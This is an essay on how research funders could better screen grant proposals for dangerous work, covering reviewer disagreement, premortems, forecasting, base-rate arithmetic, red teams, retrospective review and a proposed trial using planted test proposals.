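Reviewers' judgments of grant proposals can be very inconsistent. In an experiment published in 2018 that imitated NIH review, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 scientists score 25 real applications. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no more alike than two scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so they may have differed little in quality, and reviewers might agree more if some proposals were plainly bad or dangerous. But the review boards for 43 veterans' clinics also disagreed about a single low-risk study.

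Averaging several scores makes sense when reviewers judge quality, because their individual errors tend to cancel out. It could be a mistake when they are looking for a rare danger. If only one of three reviewers knows enough biology to see that a model could design a toxin, averaging that reviewer's score with the other two will hide the warning.

Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If one objection is enough to flag a proposal, the group flags 66% of dangerous proposals and 14% of harmless ones. If two reviewers have to object, it flags only 22% of dangerous proposals and 0.7% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the rule for combining opinions can matter as much as the questions.

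### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. *The premortem*, a summary of research on the method, describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010) in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Doing a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. That is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment did not show that the reasons they gave for the plan's failure were correct.

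*Improving Planning*, a 2017 thesis, tested premortems with 52 army cadets who worked in teams on six short field exercises. The teams committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used the army's standard way of checking a plan, and the premortem took no extra time. In another experiment, with 72 people, a premortem did not produce significantly more reasons for failure or more solutions than asking about the worst case. Asking people to imagine a bad outcome may therefore matter more than the exact wording.

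Finding problems did not always lead teams to change their plans. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams making video games. On average, each team came up with 17.8 reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. The teams often worried that their games were too complicated, but surprisingly few cut anything.

All these studies examined the risk that a project would fail. To look for the risk that it would cause harm, a funder would need to change the instruction to something like, "It is five years from now, the project met all its goals, and it led to a disaster. What happened?" This wording would help with the research agent because people could not answer that the agent might not work. The method takes little enough effort to use on every large grant, but nobody appears to have tested whether it helps people identify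 rare harms.

### Forecasting

Forecasting research offers a way to check how well people estimate risks. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent 20 years collecting experts' predictions about world events. Jason Matheny said in an interview with Statecraft that in many cases the predictions were not much better than chance. After Tetlock's research, Matheny championed forecasting tournaments at IARPA, where teams competed to predict real events.

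The tournaments showed that people can do better. Matheny treats each forecast as the truth plus a random error plus a systematic bias. Averaging many forecasts cancels out much of the random error, and it also reduces the bias if the forecasters use different information and ways of thinking. Averaging the forecasts of people with good records is more accurate still, and it also beats relying on the single person with the best record. An hour of training also improved accuracy by about 14% over a year, according to a finding from Tetlock's team that the Institute for Progress cites.

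This is good evidence for questions that have an answer within months, but forecasts become less reliable over longer periods. Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that the accuracy of the experts in the original study declined toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Forecasts about the next 30 years can't be checked in time to show who is good at making them or to let forecasters learn from their mistakes.

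A funder could break a distant risk into questions that people can check sooner. Forecasters can't reliably say whether a molecule-design model will contribute to an attack by 2050, but they may be able to predict whether another group will reproduce it within 18 months, or whether users will get around its safeguards in its first year online. Accurate answers would help a funder decide what to release, but they would not prove that the same forecasters could predict a catastrophe.

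### The arithmetic of rare dangers

A funder can compare ways of screening proposals using the same arithmetic that shows why most lie-detector alarms are false. Suppose it receives 1,000 proposals, 5 of which are dangerous, and its reviewers flag 60% of the dangerous proposals and 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

The reviewers flag 3 of the 5 dangerous proposals (60%) and about 100 of the 995 harmless ones (10%), so only about 3% of the flagged proposals are dangerous. If 50 of the 1,000 proposals were dangerous and the reviewers flagged each kind at the same rate, that share would be about 24%.

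Tools for predicting violence do better partly because what they predict is more common. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* describes a review of 24,827 people, of whom 24% offended again over about four years. High-risk ratings from tools for violent crime were right 41% of the time, according to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal*.

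Whether 3% is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged proposal. If the funder rejects every flagged proposal, it loses about 100 harmless projects to stop 3 dangerous ones. If an expert instead spends a day reviewing each one, the funder pays for about 34 days of work for each dangerous project it finds, which would be cheap if the project could cause a disaster.

The funder could therefore send flagged proposals to a second, stricter review. Suppose this review upholds the flag on 80% of the dangerous proposals and 5% of the harmless ones. The funder could also make the first review more cautious, so that it catches 90% of the dangerous proposals but flags 30% of the harmless ones. The table compares the results.

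| Process | Proposals sent to second review | Dangerous proposals flagged at the end (of 5) | Harmless proposals flagged at the end | Share of final flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review only | None | 3.0 | 100 | 3% |
| First review, then stricter review | 103 | 2.4 | 5 | 33% |
| More cautious first review, then stricter review | 303 | 3.6 | 15 | 19% |

Adding the stricter review removes 95% of the false alarms, but the overall hit rate falls from 60% to 48%. The experts who do this review never see the two dangerous proposals that the first review missed, and they wrongly clear some of those it caught. Making the first review more cautious raises the overall hit rate to 72%, but the experts have to read three times as many proposals.

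The calculation also assumes that the stricter reviewers do not repeat the first reviewers' mistakes. If both groups rely on the applicant's self-assessment and it omits the danger, both may miss it. The second group needs different information, such as test results or a conversation with the team, and preferably different expertise.

Random audits find few misses at these rates. In the example with only one review, about 900 proposals go unflagged, including 2 dangerous ones. Auditing 25% of the unflagged proposals, the maximum under the 2026 biology policy, would mean reading about 225. Even if auditors recognized every danger they saw, they would have only a 44% chance of finding at least one of the 2 dangerous proposals. A funder would learn little about its hit rate from one audit that found no misses, though it could learn more by combining several years of audits.

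### Which reforms would help?

In its 2023 comment to DARPA, the Institute for Progress proposed that the agency first ask a wide range of people to list a program's possible harms. Forecasters would then estimate how likely an adversary was to misuse, steal or copy the technology within a set period, and how much damage this could do. The forecasters could be a dedicated team, DARPA's existing Tech Council or the program managers themselves. The institute wanted most forecasts to be about whether something would happen while the forecasters were still at the agency, so that DARPA could measure their accuracy.

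Numerical estimates would avoid disputes over vague terms such as "reasonably anticipated". They would also let a funder compare programs and notice when a manager's estimates were always low. The added burden would be moderate, mainly staff time and training.

However, past results can't show whether very small probabilities are right. If each of 100 programs had a 1% chance of serious misuse, there would be a 37% chance that none of them was misused. If the risk were 0.1%, the chance of no misuse would be 90%. Two years' worth of DARPA programs with no serious misuse would therefore fit either estimate, although one is ten times the other. A funder should use the numbers to decide which programs need a closer look, not to approve a program because its estimate falls just below a limit.

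**Independent red teams.** Forecasts do not help with a danger that nobody has listed. A red team can look for ways to misuse a technology or get around its safeguards. Matheny also asked IARPA's managers to propose a red team, and he told Statecraft that its members should sincerely try to break the technology and should not be friends with the program manager. The Institute for Progress also wanted red teams and security experts to check the forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

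Using a red team would address the conflict of interest in self-assessment better than a longer form would, but it is expensive, because a useful red team needs skilled people, time and access to unpublished work. The team's report could be dangerous if it explained how to misuse the project, so the funder would have to restrict who could read it. It makes sense to use red teams only for proposals that an earlier review has flagged, plus a few unflagged ones chosen at random. For AI projects, the team should also test what a system might do without a malicious user.

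**Questions at milestones.** DARPA-style agencies already review teams each year to decide whether to stop funding those that are not succeeding. They could use the same review to ask whether a team's successful work is dangerous.

Ethics committees' experience suggests that annual forms would not be enough. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) reports that committees check only a small percentage of studies after approval, often lack the staff and expertise to do more, and tend to accept minimal reports. Tying payments to independent test results, as in the research agent example, would work better but would delay some harmless projects.

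**Retrospective review.** Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing a project after it ends to compare its predicted harms and benefits with what happened. The researchers would do this first, and ethics committee members, participants and local communities could join in. Committees might discover that they always overestimate certain risks, or researchers might discover that they overestimate benefits. The proposal is about research on people, particularly in wars and disasters, but a research funder could use the same method.

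The review would be fairly cheap if funders used it only for innovative or risky projects. Dawson and colleagues do not want another compulsory form, and they admit that researchers may hide problems if honesty could lead to lawsuits or lost funding. They see the review mainly as a way to learn, though they accept that serious violations must have consequences. They also say someone should test whether the review works.

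Checking outcomes when a grant ends can miss rare and distant harms. A dangerous project will usually have hurt nobody by then, and a good outcome may be luck. Reviewers should also look for near misses and wrong predictions, such as a model that gained an ability the team had not expected. They could look again after three or five years to see who had copied the work and how people were using it. This would improve the questions for later applicants but could not undo a release.

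A funder could measure how often its reviewers catch dangerous research by planting proposals that contain a known danger. The 2009 undercover test of review boards did this on a very small scale. The funder would also need to plant harmless proposals, because reviewers who flag everything would catch every dangerous one.

The tests would take up reviewers' time and could damage their trust, so the funder should tell them in advance that it plants proposals, without saying which ones. This might make them more alert, which would be a benefit if the testing continued. Someone would also have to write proposals that are realistic without explaining how to cause harm. Early results would be imprecise. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted dangers, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The tests could also include only dangers that their designers had thought of.

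Planted proposals are the best reform to start with because they would help a funder judge the others. Without a way to measure what share of dangerous projects reviewers catch, a funder could spend years adding forecasts, red teams and forms and not know whether they helped.

### A trial that a funder could run

The trial could start with invented proposals instead of real funding decisions. Outside experts would write 20 realistic proposals that each contain a serious danger, then write a harmless version of each, changing as little as possible. For example, one version of a protein-design project might put an unrestricted model online, while the other designs only enzymes for laundry detergent. Some dangers should involve misuse, some accidents, and some a system that works as intended but becomes hard to control. A separate panel would check that it could tell the dangerous versions from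 the harmless ones, and security specialists would remove any details that could help an attacker.

The funder would recruit 120 reviewers and randomly split them into two groups. One group would use the funder's existing form, and the other would answer specific questions about what could happen if the project succeeded, who could copy it, what the system could do without supervision and what the team planned to release. This first test can't include applicants' answers, so both groups would read the same proposals and differ only in the questions they were asked. Each reviewer would read five dangerous and five harmless proposals in random order, and never both versions of the same proposal.

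The main results would be the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the time per proposal. A simple trial would need about 95 independent readings of dangerous proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 60%. Readings by the same reviewer, or of the same proposal, are not fully independent, so it is safer to plan for about 300, which sixty reviewers could provide by reading five dangerous proposals each. At an hour per proposal, the whole trial would take 1,200 hours of reviewers' time, or $120,000 at $100 an hour, plus the cost of writing the proposals.

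Half the proposals in this test would be dangerous, far more than in real life, so reviewers might become unusually suspicious. The comparison between the groups would still be fair, but reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the dangerous proposals than they would in practice. If the new questions did well, the funder could then try them in real funding rounds, with a few planted proposals among hundreds of ordinary ones.

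In that stage, the funder's programs would switch to the new questions in random order over two years. Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that such trials, which randomize whole groups instead of individuals, were feasible for surgical checklists. The analysis should count each program as using the new questions from its assigned date, even if its staff ignore them, to avoid the main flaw in the randomized checklist trial. Outside experts who don't know which form a team filled in would judge whether its final plan was safer than its first. The funder would also record delays and ask people who had considered applying whether the questions had discouraged them.

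The trial could not show whether the questions prevent catastrophes, because even a large funder would see too few of them to measure a difference. The funder can still define success in advance. For example, it might commit to keeping the new questions only if the hit rate rises by at least 10 percentage points and the false alarm rate rises by no more than 5, and to publishing the results either way.
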